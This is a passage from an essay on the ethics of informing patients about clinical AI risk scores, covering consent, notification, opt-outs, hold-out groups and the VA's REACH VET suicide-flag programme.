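The woman with a 12% risk could refuse intensive care, but nobody had asked her whether software should estimate her risk. Clinicians do not usually discuss risk classifiers and similar tools with patients, even though the tools affect treatment, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025).

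Consider a man who sees a psychiatrist about insomnia. Every night, software reads his record and estimates his risk of a suicide attempt. One morning it flags him, and a nurse phones to offer help with a safety plan. The clinic could have asked him about four separate things:

- Use of his record: may the software read his notes, and may its developer use them to build the next version?
- Being scored: may the clinic estimate his risk of suicide?
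- Being told the score: does he want to know the result?
- The action: does he want the nurse's help?

Ordinary consent to treatment covers only the action. The patient can end the nurse's call, but by then the software has read his notes and his score is on file, where the next doctor may see it. He might also give different answers to the four questions. He could welcome the call but hate the idea of software reading his therapy notes, or accept being scored but prefer not to hear the result.

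People can also be comfortable with a use of their data and still want to be told about it. In *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, 64% of 199 respondents were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, and 91% wanted to be notified if this happened. At least 55% must therefore have been comfortable with the use and also wanted notification.

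### Asking and telling

A clinic that needs a patient's consent to calculate a risk score has to wait until the patient agrees, while a clinic that only has to notify the patient can go ahead without permission. A patient who has been told about the scoring can still ask what the software does, correct a mistake in their record, complain, or find another clinic if there is one nearby.

A notice can be general or individual. A poster in the waiting room can tell all patients that the clinic scores them, but someone has to speak to a patient to tell him that the software has flagged him. General notices are often too vague to be useful. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* recommends describing what the AI does in a patient's care, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control. "We use AI to improve your care" is too vague to meet this standard. A notice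 that meets it is "Software reads your notes each night to estimate your risk of suicide, and a nurse may phone you if it is high."

Getting consent to scoring takes a lot of staff time because staff have to ask every patient before the software has flagged anyone. Spending three minutes with each of the 10,000 patients in the earlier example would take 500 hours, mostly on the 8,455 people the algorithm never flags. Hospitals can save this time by adding a line to the admission form. However, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) point out in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* that patients rarely read or understand these long forms, and that their only alternative to signing is to go without care at that clinic. A signature obtained this way is closer to notification than to consent, and it notifies patients poorly if they don't read the form.

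Spector-Bagdady and London would reserve consent for choices that depend on a patient's values, such as whether to let a chatbot screen her for depression. They treat a sepsis warning in the electronic record as part of the hospital environment, like standards for sterile operating rooms. Patients usually cannot opt out of either, so the hospital has to justify both by showing that they are safe, effective and fair. Suicide risk scores are harder to classify because they run in the background for everybody, as sepsis warnings do, but draw on some of the most private things patients tell their doctors.

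### Four arguments for disclosure

Many ethicists hold that it is wrong for a clinician not to tell patients that she used machine learning (software that learns patterns from data). The philosopher Hatherley (2024) rejects this view in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*. He discusses four arguments for it, each of which can be stated as two premises that together imply a duty to tell patients.

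| Argument | Premise about the algorithm | Premise about patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Using it exposes patients to serious dangers, such as biased predictions | Patients have a right to know about serious dangers before they accept care |
| Rights | Patients cannot refuse it if they do not know about it | Patients have a right to refuse care that involves it |
| Materiality | Knowing about it would change many patients' decisions | Consent is valid only if patients know what matters to their decision |
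| Autonomy | It brings in values that patients may not share and reasoning that doctors may be unable to explain | Patients are entitled to share in decisions about their care |

Hatherley thinks supporters of the risk argument exaggerate some of the dangers. They worry that attackers could trick the software with manipulated data, but he replies that such attacks are easy to detect and more likely to serve insurance fraud than to hurt anyone. He accepts that a model may do worse in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups, but thinks the hospital should then fix the model, limit its role or stop using it rather than ask patients to accept the danger. He also sees a double standard, because doctors don't warn patients about their own prejudices.

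But a model can be good enough to use and still carry some risk that nobody knows how to remove. Surgeons warn patients about such risks, and the warning doesn't excuse careless surgery. Hatherley also suggests that clinicians may be more likely to act on their own biases than on the software's, since people tend to distrust algorithms, but the earlier experiment with biased advice suggests that they often trust them too much.

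The rights argument draws on the ethicists Ploug and Holm, who defend a right to refuse AI based on reasonable worries about its possible effects on society. Hatherley objects that people also have reasonable worries about managed care, in which American insurers limit treatment to control costs, but have no right to refuse it. A right to refuse AI might also require hospitals to keep a second set of equipment for patients who refused machine learning. These seem good objections to such a broad right, though a narrower one might still be defensible.

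The materiality argument is the closest to existing law, which requires doctors to disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. Hatherley replies that an algorithm is only one of many influences on a doctor's advice, such as half-remembered lectures and her last 30 patients, and nobody expects her to list them all. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) respond to a similar argument that compares using an AI tool to asking a colleague. They say that clinicians usually receive an AI tool's output without requesting it, that the output tends to prompt an action, and that such tools are hard to explain and often lack proof of benefit. For risk scores, the point about prompting an action is the most convincing, because a score can lead directly to a response team being paged, unlike the other influences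 Hatherley lists. The point about explanation is weaker, since a nurse can explain NEWS2 in a minute.

Hatherley argues that patients' preferences alone cannot settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to reveal his sexuality. The example supports Hatherley's point, but a risk score may be the reason for a treatment, whereas a doctor's sexuality has no bearing on it.

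Hatherley adds that people who distrust algorithms may not distrust doctors who use them, and that a reasonable patient would not share an irrational distrust. In a survey cited by Stanford Health Policy, 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI. This is some evidence against the first point, although being uncomfortable is different from refusing treatment. The second point assumes that the distrust is irrational, but a patient who learns that the hospital never tested its model on people like her has a good reason to hesitate.

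Supporters of the autonomy argument worry about models that favour longer life over comfort, or that use a threshold the patient would reject. Hatherley replies that this does little harm if the clinician knows what values the model contains and still talks through the options. Textbooks also contain values, and if nobody can explain a model's output, telling the patient that it came from a machine does not explain it.

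That reply depends on the clinician having the time and knowledge for such a conversation. Hatherley also limits his whole case against disclosure to software that informs a clinician's decision. When software summons a team or places a default order, the action may start before anyone has talked to the patient. His case therefore applies less to hospitals that automate more.

### Could disclosure protect the hospital?

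Hatherley also claims that a duty to disclose could harm patients by helping clinicians, hospitals and developers avoid accountability. Suppose a hospital's admission form mentions "predictive software", and the software then misses sepsis in a man over 80 because it works badly in people that old. The hospital could tell his family that he had known about the software and accepted it, when the real fault was using it on him.

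Spector-Bagdady and London cite the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen's view that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good grounds for believing an AI recommendation. They argue that asking for consent does not make it ethical to use a tool the doctor has reason to think is faulty, because patients cannot judge or correct the fault. This seems right, and it means a hospital should establish that a model works before considering what to tell patients.

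Hatherley warns that notifying patients could weaken accountability for mistakes, but gives no example of this happening. A hospital can notify patients and remain fully answerable, just as a surgeon can, so this risk isn't enough to justify keeping quiet about models that work. Secrecy can also protect a hospital from accountability, because if an elderly man's family never learn that software was monitoring him for sepsis, they won't think to ask why it missed the condition.

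His conclusion also covers only whether a clinician who says nothing does something wrong, and leaves open whether it would be better to speak. A doctor may do no wrong by not mentioning a score, while her hospital still ought to tell the public that it scores every patient. Voters could also demand notification simply because most of them want it. Requiring notification in the United States would probably take new rules, because the law professor Sara Gerke explains in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that current consent doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases.

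### Matching the duty to the tool

Mello, Char and Xu (2025) argue that telling patients about every tool would overwhelm them and could erode their trust. Under their framework, as the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises it, what clinicians should disclose depends on how much physical harm the tool could do and how far patients could act on the information. Even when clinicians need not mention a tool at the bedside, Mello and colleagues want the organisation to be open about its use of AI and to involve patients in overseeing it.

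Some of the earlier examples show how the two factors might work. A rule that kept high-risk patients out of intensive care could cause deaths, and a family who knew about it could demand a second opinion, so the case for telling them is very strong. An error in a ward's early warning score could also be serious, but a patient can do little with the information in the middle of the night. A default order for a palliative care consultation carries little physical risk, but a patient who knows about it can easily decline the visit, so only the second factor favours disclosure.

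One weakness of the framework is that hospitals partly control how far patients can act. A hospital that let nobody object to its software would seem to owe its patients less information. The framework works better if the second factor includes what patients could do if the hospital let them. Stein and colleagues avoid the problem by holding that some people value knowing about AI in their care even when they cannot refuse it.

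One proposal sets out three levels of notification and consent. For most tools, written notice on a website or in a leaflet is enough. Tools of intermediate risk need assent, where staff mention the tool and use it only if the patient agrees, much as they do before putting in a drip. High-risk tools need full informed consent, with a discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives. Intermediate-risk tools also need full consent if refusing them would put the patient in more danger.

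The risk of the whole arrangement counts, not just the risk of the model. A prediction of death within three months does little harm by itself, but staff in an acute hospital may take it to mean that treatment is futile. However, the top level includes less reliable tools, which leaves it open to Spector-Bagdady and London's objection that a tool too unreliable to use without a warning may be too unreliable to use at all.

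In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu argue that patients should be able to accept or refuse a system they deal with directly, such as a chatbot that prepares them for surgery, but that hospitals can run administrative software without asking them. A ward risk score fits neither category, because patients never interact with it, but it can bring a team they have never met to their bedside.

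For most risk scores, a clear general notice and ordinary consent to any action that follows seem enough, though the suicide score is one of the most likely exceptions.

### The 2018 recommendations on suicide prediction

McKernan, Clayton and Walsh (2018) say in *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* that health systems should tell both patients and clinicians four things before using AI to predict suicide: the algorithms can be wrong, they monitor highly sensitive material such as psychiatry notes, they might recommend actions that are not immediately apparent, and they might prompt an intervention without a clinician doing anything.

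Being told that software can act without a clinician matters most to patients who assume that their psychiatrist reads every flag first. McKernan and colleagues imagine an algorithm that uses data from a wearable device to alert a clinician, the patient, a relative or the police. Clinicians also need to know when software can act without them, because otherwise they can't warn their patients.

Patients and clinicians would both sign consent forms. Consent would expire and the health system would ask again each year, because the technology changes quickly. Researchers would write versions of the forms for all reading levels and test whether people understood them. Patients able to make their own decisions could opt out of monitoring when they came for treatment, even if this made the system more complicated to run.

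The proposal leaves it unclear what happens to a patient who neither signs nor opts out. The consent form implies that the clinic needs his signature before monitoring him, while the opt-out implies that it can monitor him unless he objects. Even a patient who signs in January has not agreed to a police visit in June, when he may be in a very different state of mind. At most, the form has warned him that such a visit is possible. Practice has been looser than the recommendations, even at Vanderbilt, where all three people who made them worked. A later trial of suicide alerts there went ahead under a waiver of consent.

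### What patients want to know

Most American adults want to be told when AI is used in their health care. For *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), Platt, Nong and colleagues surveyed 2,021 of them in mid-2023, after showing them a video about AI in health care. When asked how true it was that notification mattered to them, 62.7% chose "very true" and 4.8% "not at all true". The average was 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.15 for the use of health information and 3.13 for the use of tissue samples in an earlier study. The average was higher among people aged 60 or over (3.57) than among those under 30 (3.14), and higher among white respondents (3.46) than black respondents (3.21).

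Platt and colleagues conclude that health systems now have to decide when and how to notify patients, not whether to. That may be premature, because survey respondents could say yes to notification without having to choose between a notice and a shorter appointment, or say what they would do with the information.

Opinion is more divided about consent than about notification. Patient advisers surveyed by Stein and colleagues gave an average of 4.48 out of 5 to the statement that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but only 3.33 to the statement that patients should be able to opt out. The survey had just 21 respondents, nearly all white and most with a degree. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two-thirds of participants (28 people) thought it important to help decide whether AI was used in their care.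 Some of the others were happy to leave that decision to their doctors but still wanted to know about it.

A hospital can't take patients' silence about risk scores as agreement, because patients who don't know that hospitals use the scores won't ask about them. According to *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools*, only 40% of 313 patients at an American safety-net hospital, which serves many people on low incomes, had heard of AI that predicts illness or death. Awareness among all the hospital's patients may be lower, because only 5% of those invited responded and most respondents were comfortable with technology.

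Patients may want to know that a hospital uses risk scores without wanting to know their own. In *Attitudes towards Risk Prediction in a Help Seeking Population*, Mantell, Baumeister and colleagues (2021) surveyed people making their first visit to early detection centres for mental disorders in Cologne, Munich and Dresden. They asked in writing whether people would use a hypothetical method that could predict which diseases they would get. Of the 269 who answered, 49% said yes, 35% no, and 10% yes under certain conditions, while 6% had no firm view.

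People on both sides wanted control over their lives. Those in favour hoped to prevent illness or plan for it, while many of those against thought the knowledge would frighten them, take over their plans or make them ill. One wrote that they would just be waiting to become ill. The question covered every kind of disease. It also did not distinguish between being scored and learning the score, so some of the 35% might accept a score that only their doctor saw.

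The US Department of Veterans Affairs flags about 6,000 veterans a month, mainly for suicide risk, and in each case asks a clinician who knows the veteran to get in touch. At one of its facilities, most clinicians did so, but only 7% told the veteran about the flag. The others may have worried about how patients would react.

A survey published in 2020 tested that worry with 102 veterans on a psychiatric ward, who each read three scripts for the conversation. In the programme's own script, the clinician says that the veteran's record shows a raised risk of outcomes such as hospital admission and death from illness or suicide. In the second, she calls the result a screening and explains that it doesn't apply to most of the people it identifies. In the third, she names the facts in the record that led to the flag and asks for the veteran's own ideas about lowering the risk. The third script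 was preferred by 42%, the programme's by 29% and the screening one by 28%, but the gap could be due to chance.

When veterans were asked to imagine the conversation in their favourite script, 78% disagreed that they would feel hopeless afterwards. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Only 54% of those who took a questionnaire returned it, and the researchers had not chosen people whom the programme had flagged. It is also easier to imagine a kind phone call while on a ward with nurses nearby than to get one alone at home. The veterans mostly advised clinicians to listen, be respectful and care, and little of their advice concerned statistics.

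### Telling someone about a flag that is probably wrong

Suppose that the man with insomnia has a 4% risk of a suicide attempt within three months, like the outpatients in the earlier example. If the model's estimates are accurate, the nurse can correctly tell him that about four in 100 people with records like his attempt suicide in that time. Telling everyone with his score that the model predicts they will make an attempt would nearly always be wrong.

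She could also use the screening script and tell him that the result probably does not apply to him. This is true, because he probably won't attempt suicide. But he may conclude that his risk is normal, when it is about six times the average risk of 0.65% after a visit to a mental health specialist.

A truthful conversation can still cause harm. In the survey, seven of the 90 veterans who answered the question about hopelessness agreed that they would feel hopeless. At that rate, about eight of 100 flagged patients would feel hopeless after the call, twice as many as would attempt suicide. The feeling might pass quickly, and a suicide attempt can be fatal, so the calls could still be worthwhile if safety planning works. The clinic should include any distress the calls cause in H when it sets its threshold.

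The nurse could offer the same help without mentioning the software, as most clinicians at the veterans' facility apparently did. That would spare the man an alarming number that adds little to a safety plan. But he may well ask why she is calling today. If she invents a reason and he later finds the flag in his record, he may stop trusting the clinic, which could put him in more danger than the number would have. Telling him which facts led to the flag also lets him correct errors he is the person most likely to recognize, such as an accidental overdose listed as a suicide attempt.

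A good compromise is for the nurse to begin by asking the patient how he is, say that a routine check of patients' records prompted the call, and let him decide how much more to hear. *From bedside to bench* recommends finding out early whether, when and how patients want to hear about their risk, and what support should come with the news. The clinic should therefore ask every patient about this at the first appointment. If it waits until it has flagged a patient, he can guess most of his result from being asked whether he wants to know it. If he has already said he would rather not know, the nurse can still phone and offer help, but she should not lie if he asks why.

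## Opting out of scoring and refusing the action

When the nurse phones the man with insomnia, he can turn down her offer of a safety plan. He could also have refused at three earlier points if the clinic had let him, and each refusal would have spared him something different.

| When he refuses | What he avoids | What he gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Before software reads his notes | Any use of his therapy notes for scoring or for building models | The help a score might have brought, and, if he blocks all sharing, other clinicians' access to his notes |
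| Before it computes a score | Having an estimate of his suicide risk on file | A warning of danger that he and his psychiatrist had both missed |
| Before anyone gets an alert | The phone call, and staff knowing that he is high-risk | The offer of help, although the score still exists and somebody may find it later |
| When the nurse offers help | The safety plan | The safety plan |

Patients can refuse the action under their right to decline treatment, but that right does not let them opt out of being scored. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) state in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that patients in the United Kingdom need not consent before a model helps a clinician decide about their care. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* says that patients lack a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

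Declining the help can even make the score matter more. The man's file now shows a high risk score and a refused offer, and the next doctor may take the refusal as a sign of danger and consider a more forceful intervention. If he had refused to be scored, his file would contain neither, and his psychiatrist could still have asked how he was and offered the same safety plan on her own judgement.

### How England records an objection

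People in England can set a national data opt-out online or in the NHS App. The system stores the choice against their NHS number and keeps it, even after they die, unless they change it, according to NHS Digital's *National data opt-out*. The opt-out does not apply to data that an organisation passed on before the patient opted out, so the organisation should not recall that data (NHS Digital's *Understanding the national data opt-out*).

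The opt-out covers research and planning but not a patient's own care. Even for research and planning, the NHS Constitution, which NHS Digital quotes, gives people only the right to request that their information not be used beyond their own care and to have their objections considered.

The national opt-out applies to some kinds of risk stratification, the health service's name for sorting patients by predicted risk. NHS Digital's *Policy considerations for specific organisations or purposes*, last edited in November 2023, counts it as individual care when a provider who looks after the patient, or that provider's contractor, searches for people who need help. The opt-out then has no effect. Section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 allows the government to set aside the duty of confidentiality. When an organisation relies on that section, the opt-out applies unless the approval letter says otherwise.

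That exception may cover many patients. NHS England's *Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) risk stratification application template* describes an arrangement in which regional bodies called integrated care boards run risk stratification with outside suppliers, who analyse the data and send the details of high-risk patients back to their GPs. Each board has to apply to have confidentiality set aside. Under NHS Digital's rule, a patient who has opted out should then be left out of the analysis unless her board's letter waives the opt-out. She would find it very hard to know whether her opt-out applies, because software processes patients' records and GPs receive the names of those at high risk whichever legal route the organisation takes.

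Patients can also object at their general practice. Health Innovation Manchester's *Guidance for Primary Care* (2023) lists the codes that practices use to record these objections. One code, for a Type 1 opt-out, records dissent from "secondary use" of identifiable GP data. On that wording, the opt-out would not stop a practice from scoring its own patients to help them, since NHS Digital treats this as individual care. Another code records that the patient refuses to have her record uploaded to the local shared record. That should keep her GP notes from software that uses the shared record, but also from a hospital doctor who needs them at night.

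Neither the national choice nor these codes lets a patient refuse one particular score. A man who dislikes a suicide model but would gladly help cancer researchers has to give a single answer about research and planning, and that answer may not affect the suicide model at all. The closest equivalent in England to refusing one programme is in screening, where the national programmes for breast, bowel and cervical cancer each let people opt out of invitations. Declining an invitation is not the same as declining a score, but these opt-outs show that the health service can record and respect a narrow refusal. McKernan and colleagues asked for that kind of opt-out from suicide prediction in 2018.

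### The rights that Ploug and Holm propose

Thomas Ploug, Søren Holm and three colleagues want patients to have much more say than this. In a 2025 commentary, summarised in the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they object that the European Union's AI Act regulates medical AI by class of risk and takes no account of how individual patients feel about accuracy, bias or the role of software in their care. They propose that patients whose diagnosis or treatment plan comes from AI should have the right to ask for an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, to get a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent.

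They had argued for the second opinion at length before. The reasoning of Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, has five premises:

1. People are entitled to protect themselves effectively from harm.
2. AI is bound to harm some patients, because it will sometimes be inaccurate or biased.
3. Informed consent and a right to refuse AI altogether protect patients less effectively than a second opinion.
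4. A second opinion protects them effectively from some of the harm.
5. There is no compelling reason against such a right.

Doctors also make inaccurate and biased decisions, so the second premise alone does not distinguish AI from them. Ploug and Holm give several reasons for treating AI differently. The most convincing is that a fixed model that is wrong about a patient will repeat the error every time it receives the same data, whereas a doctor may notice her mistake if the patient asks her to think again.

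For the third premise, they argue that patients who refuse AI can avoid an error but not correct it, and lose whatever good the AI would have done. They add that as AI improves, more patients will give up their right to refuse so that they can get its benefits, much as people click "agree" without reading. The 2025 proposal still includes consent, so the two rights are best seen as complementary.

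A second opinion suits a diagnosis better than a risk score. Another doctor can check whether a patient has pneumonia today, but if one model puts a patient's risk at 12% and another at 4%, her later health will not show which was right. Patients are also unlikely to ask for a second opinion unless they know they were flagged. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, second opinions could correct some of the 1,485 false alarms, but the 40 people whom the algorithm missed would have no reason to seek one.

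Ploug and Holm suggest that another AI system could give the second opinion cheaply and quickly enough for urgent care, where getting one is now impractical. The second system would have to be independent of the first, and they accept that nobody has worked out what independence requires. Two models built from one hospital's records could easily make the same mistakes.

The right concerning public data rests on a separate argument. Some studies suggest that software can predict depression from people's Instagram photos and tweets. Ploug's *The Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023) argues that nobody should make such predictions without the person's explicit consent, because they invite social control and stigma. A critic replied that people may have reason to prefer control based on accurate predictions, and that allowing them to consent burdens them unfairly. Ploug rejects both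 objections in *People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023).

The worry about burdens is partly justified when an employer or insurer asks, since refusing may look like an admission. Even so, this right seems the easiest of the four to defend, because a person who posts a holiday photo is not seeking care. It would not help the man with insomnia, because his score comes from his medical record.

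### Three objections to letting patients refuse

Patients who opt out of scoring may miss a benefit without ever learning of it, because they do not know whether the software would have flagged them. A patient who turns down surgery for a tumour, by contrast, knows that she has the tumour.

Opting out of scoring carries a real loss, but it is often small on average. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, a typical patient who opts out gives up a 0.6% chance of a correct flag and avoids a nearly 15% chance of a false one. If the flag starts a mild action with a threshold of 2%, she loses a net benefit of 0.003, equivalent to about a 1 in 340 chance of a warranted action. If it starts a more burdensome action with a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is negative and she is better off opting out. Patients at higher than average risk have more to lose and may not know they are at higher risk.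 This is a reason to explain the odds to patients, who could then choose much as people do when deciding whether to have cancer screening.

Selective refusal can also distort the model for those who stay. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a psychiatric admission in their records. Half were admitted against their will and have an 8% risk of a suicide attempt, and half went in willingly and have a 4% risk, but the records don't distinguish the two groups. The model correctly gives all of them a risk of 6%. Then 400 of the patients admitted against their will opt out because of bad memories of coercion. Among the 600 who remain, 28 attempts are expected, so the retrained model estimates a risk of 4.7%. If the clinic's threshold is 5%, none of the 600 are flagged any longer, including 100 whose true risk is 8%.

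The new estimate is right on average for the 600, so the harm falls on patients who resemble the refusers but did not opt out, and on any other clinic that buys the model. Chislett and colleagues see the same problem in data from volunteers. Researchers can balance a sample by age or sex, but not by an unrecorded characteristic.

If only a few patients opt out, the model will hardly change. A clinic can reduce the effect further by asking separately about scoring and about using patients' notes to build the model, since a patient who does not want a score may still agree to the use of his notes.

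The last objection is that a clinician who has seen a score cannot forget it. If a woman refuses scoring after her doctor has read "12%", he may keep looking for signs that she is ill. Ploug and Holm cite psychological research on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports existing beliefs, though they think people can overcome it. Jabbour's experiment with biased advice also suggests that a number on the screen is hard to disregard, although nobody had asked the clinicians to ignore the AI.

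This objection concerns only the timing of a refusal, so patients still have the right to refuse. To be effective, a refusal has to be entered in the software before the doctor sees the score. If it comes later, the hospital could offer an assessment by someone who has not seen the score.

### Opt-in, opt-out or no choice

Under opt-in, a service scores only patients who have agreed, while under opt-out it scores everyone who has not objected. The difference matters most for people who are undecided, because the default determines whether many of them are scored. In the German survey about predicting disease, roughly one person in six set conditions or had no firm view.

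| | Opt-in | Opt-out | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward deterioration alert | Patients too ill to answer go without | Staff must remember at night who has no score | Everyone gets the same watch |
| Pregnancy risk score | Each woman decides before anyone looks for a problem, but a busy midwife may forget to ask | Some women first hear of the score when it is high | Extra tests may follow from a prediction a woman never wanted |
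| Suicide flag | People who never return the form go without, and some will be at high risk | People who object can leave, if the clinic has told them that they can | Some patients may stop confiding in their therapist |

Scoring patients on a hospital ward without giving them a choice seems right. The software uses measurements that nurses would take anyway, many patients are unable to decide, and missing an hour's warning can be fatal. Patients do need a say over the action that follows the score.

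Pregnancy allows much more time. Ji and Wang (2026), in *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, imagine a woman whose predicted risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, moves from moderate to high at 22 weeks. She now has weekly visits, home blood pressure readings and an extra ultrasound. The staff mean to reassure her, but she may take this as proof that her body is failing, and sleep badly between visits. Research on prenatal screening has found that false alarms raise short-term anxiety even after doctors rule out the problem. Ji and Wang stress that almost no direct evidence exists on how women react to AI risk scores, so the comparison with screening is only suggestive.

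A pregnant woman who refuses scoring also gives up benefits, such as the chance to take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia. She might refuse for non-medical reasons, such as the risk that employers or insurers could obtain her score, which Ji and Wang warn about. Sensible women will differ on these matters, and a midwife can raise them at the first appointment, so opt-in is practical here. Consenting once may not be enough, though, because the software can revise the score for months. The midwife should also ask how the woman wants to hear about changes.

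An opt-out looks like the best compromise for the suicide flag. Patients in a crisis often don't return forms, which counts against an opt-in. The notes are so private that offering no choice could drive away people who have already had coercive care. But the clinic should tell patients about the opt-out, because one they have never heard of amounts to no choice, and should let them use it without justifying themselves to their psychiatrist.

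### Leaving some patients unscored on purpose

Health services sometimes have reason to withhold scores from patients who never objected to them. When clinicians act on a useful score, they prevent some of the outcomes it predicts, which makes the resulting data less reliable for developing the score's replacement.

Suppose GPs receive a list of 1,000 patients who each have a 20% risk of an emergency admission within a year, and that closer follow-up halves the risk. With that follow-up, 100 of them are admitted. A model retrained on that year's records estimates the risk for such patients at 10%. If GPs act only when the estimated risk is above 15%, they stop the extra follow-up, and the next year 200 of these patients are admitted.

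A hold-out group prevents this. The service picks, say, 100 of the 1,000 patients at random and does not send their scores to the GPs. About 20 of the 100 have an emergency admission, so a new model trained only on this group still predicts a 20% risk. Withholding the scores leads to ten extra admissions a year, or fewer if GPs spot some of these patients unaided, but total admissions in the second year are about 110 instead of 200.

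Patients in a hold-out group can have the same treatments as anyone else, but their doctors don't get the score. The group resembles the comparison group in a trial, such as the patients with kidney injury whose doctors got no pop-up, but its main purpose is to keep the model accurate. If patients are chosen for it at random, the service can also use it as a trial comparison group. Instead of using a hold-out group, researchers could in principle record every action that a score prompted and correct for it, but Chislett and colleagues think most British health care lacks the computer systems to do so.

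Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing the group. Picking individuals at random gives the most representative data. Picking whole hospitals or districts at random gives neighbours the same care but creates a postcode lottery, and a few unusual districts can skew the data. Asking for volunteers best respects patients' choices but produces the worst model, because people who volunteer differ from those who do not.

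It is therefore hard to decide whether patients in the unscored group must consent. British patients can be scored without their consent, but Chislett and colleagues suggest that it may be ethically necessary to ask before leaving them unscored, because the score is meant to benefit them, while leaving them out benefits other people. But if the service asks, the group will consist only of volunteers, which makes the model less accurate and could harm everyone, including the patients who were asked.

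Chislett and colleagues resolve this case by case, contrasting two models. SPARRA estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year for patients in Scotland. GPs weigh the score with many other facts and have months to act, so a missing score is likely to do little harm, and the case for a hold-out group without consent is fairly good. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, which can kill within hours. Chislett and colleagues say that withholding its warnings would grossly violate research ethics with or without consent, because the danger is immediate and the patients are too ill to agree freely.

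The judgement about sepsis assumes that the warnings help. Chislett and colleagues assume that an accurate model benefits patients, and hold that genuine uncertainty about this could exist only when a hospital first introduces one. But even the accurate kidney alert may have done harm, and few hospitals test how a model affects patients, so the uncertainty can last for years. While a hospital does not know whether its alert saves lives, withholding it from some patients at random is a fair test, with the usual safeguards of a trial. Once the hospital has good evidence that the alert works, the objection to withholding it from very sick people is decisive.

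That leaves slower scores like SPARRA, where Chislett and colleagues worry that secret hold-out groups could damage trust in the health service. The service could instead announce that it leaves a random few per cent of patients unscored each year, explain why, and let anyone insist on being scored. This would introduce some bias, since anxious or well-informed patients would be most likely to insist. If few did, the group would still be far more representative than one made up of volunteers.

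## Suicide risk flags

REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment) is the veterans' programme mentioned earlier, in which clinicians contact people whom an algorithm has flagged for suicide risk. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run it throughout its health system since 2017. The National Institute of Mental Health's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk* calls it the country's first clinical use of a validated algorithm to identify suicide risk.

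### From the monthly list to the phone call

Every month, software estimates the suicide risk of everyone who has had VA care in the past two years. The original model used 61 variables, including recent suicide attempts, diagnoses, prescriptions and emergency visits. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that, at each of 141 sites, the software flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores, which would be 40 patients at a site with 40,000.

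The names appear on a dashboard, where a coordinator at the site identifies the right clinician for each case and tells them about the flag. According to McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, the clinician reviews the veteran's care, considers changes, contacts the veteran and documents these steps. The changes might include a safety plan, closer contact or help in coping with a stressful event. Veterans can decline whatever the clinician offers. According to Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions*, the conversations have no script, so a veteran may hear something different from all three versions in the survey described earlier.

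A VA official told Congress that staff either contact the veteran or first decide whether contact is necessary. The clinician can therefore override the flag.

The threshold is a rank within each site, which keeps the workload predictable because roughly one patient in 1,000 is flagged, however ill the patients are. But setting a threshold by rank does not involve weighing harm against benefit. It also treats veterans with the same risk differently, because someone in the top 0.1% at a site with mostly healthy patients might be below the threshold at a site with many psychiatric patients.

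Suicide is rare even among patients ranked at highest risk. Of 30,288 veterans flagged between March 2017 and June 2018, 84 (0.28%, or about one in 360) died by suicide within six months. Another 158 died of accidents and other external causes, so a clinician who asks only about suicidal thoughts may miss a more likely danger.

Most suicides happen among people without a flag. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who cut the model down to 61 variables, says in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* that the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk account for 2% to 3% of suicides among VA patients. He thinks the VA could use the same money and effort to reach three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide if it applied a different model to patients who have recently been in hospital. Neither approach would reach veterans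 who don't use VA health care, and the VA told Nextgov that around 60% of veterans who died by suicide had received none in the previous two years.

### Fewer recorded attempts, but no clear fall in deaths

Whether the programme works is hard to tell because the algorithm flags people when they are doing badly, and many would have improved without a call. To address this, McCarthy and colleagues made three comparisons using the records of 173,313 people.

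The share of flagged veterans with a recorded suicide attempt was 10 percentage points lower in the six months after the flag than in the six months before it. Among veterans just below the threshold for a flag, who ranked between the top 0.3% and the top 0.1%, the share fell by 4 points, 6 points less than among flagged veterans. The researchers then ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. In those records, the share fell by 4 points more among veterans who would have been flagged than among those just below the threshold. That leaves 2 points of the 6-point difference that could be due to the programme.

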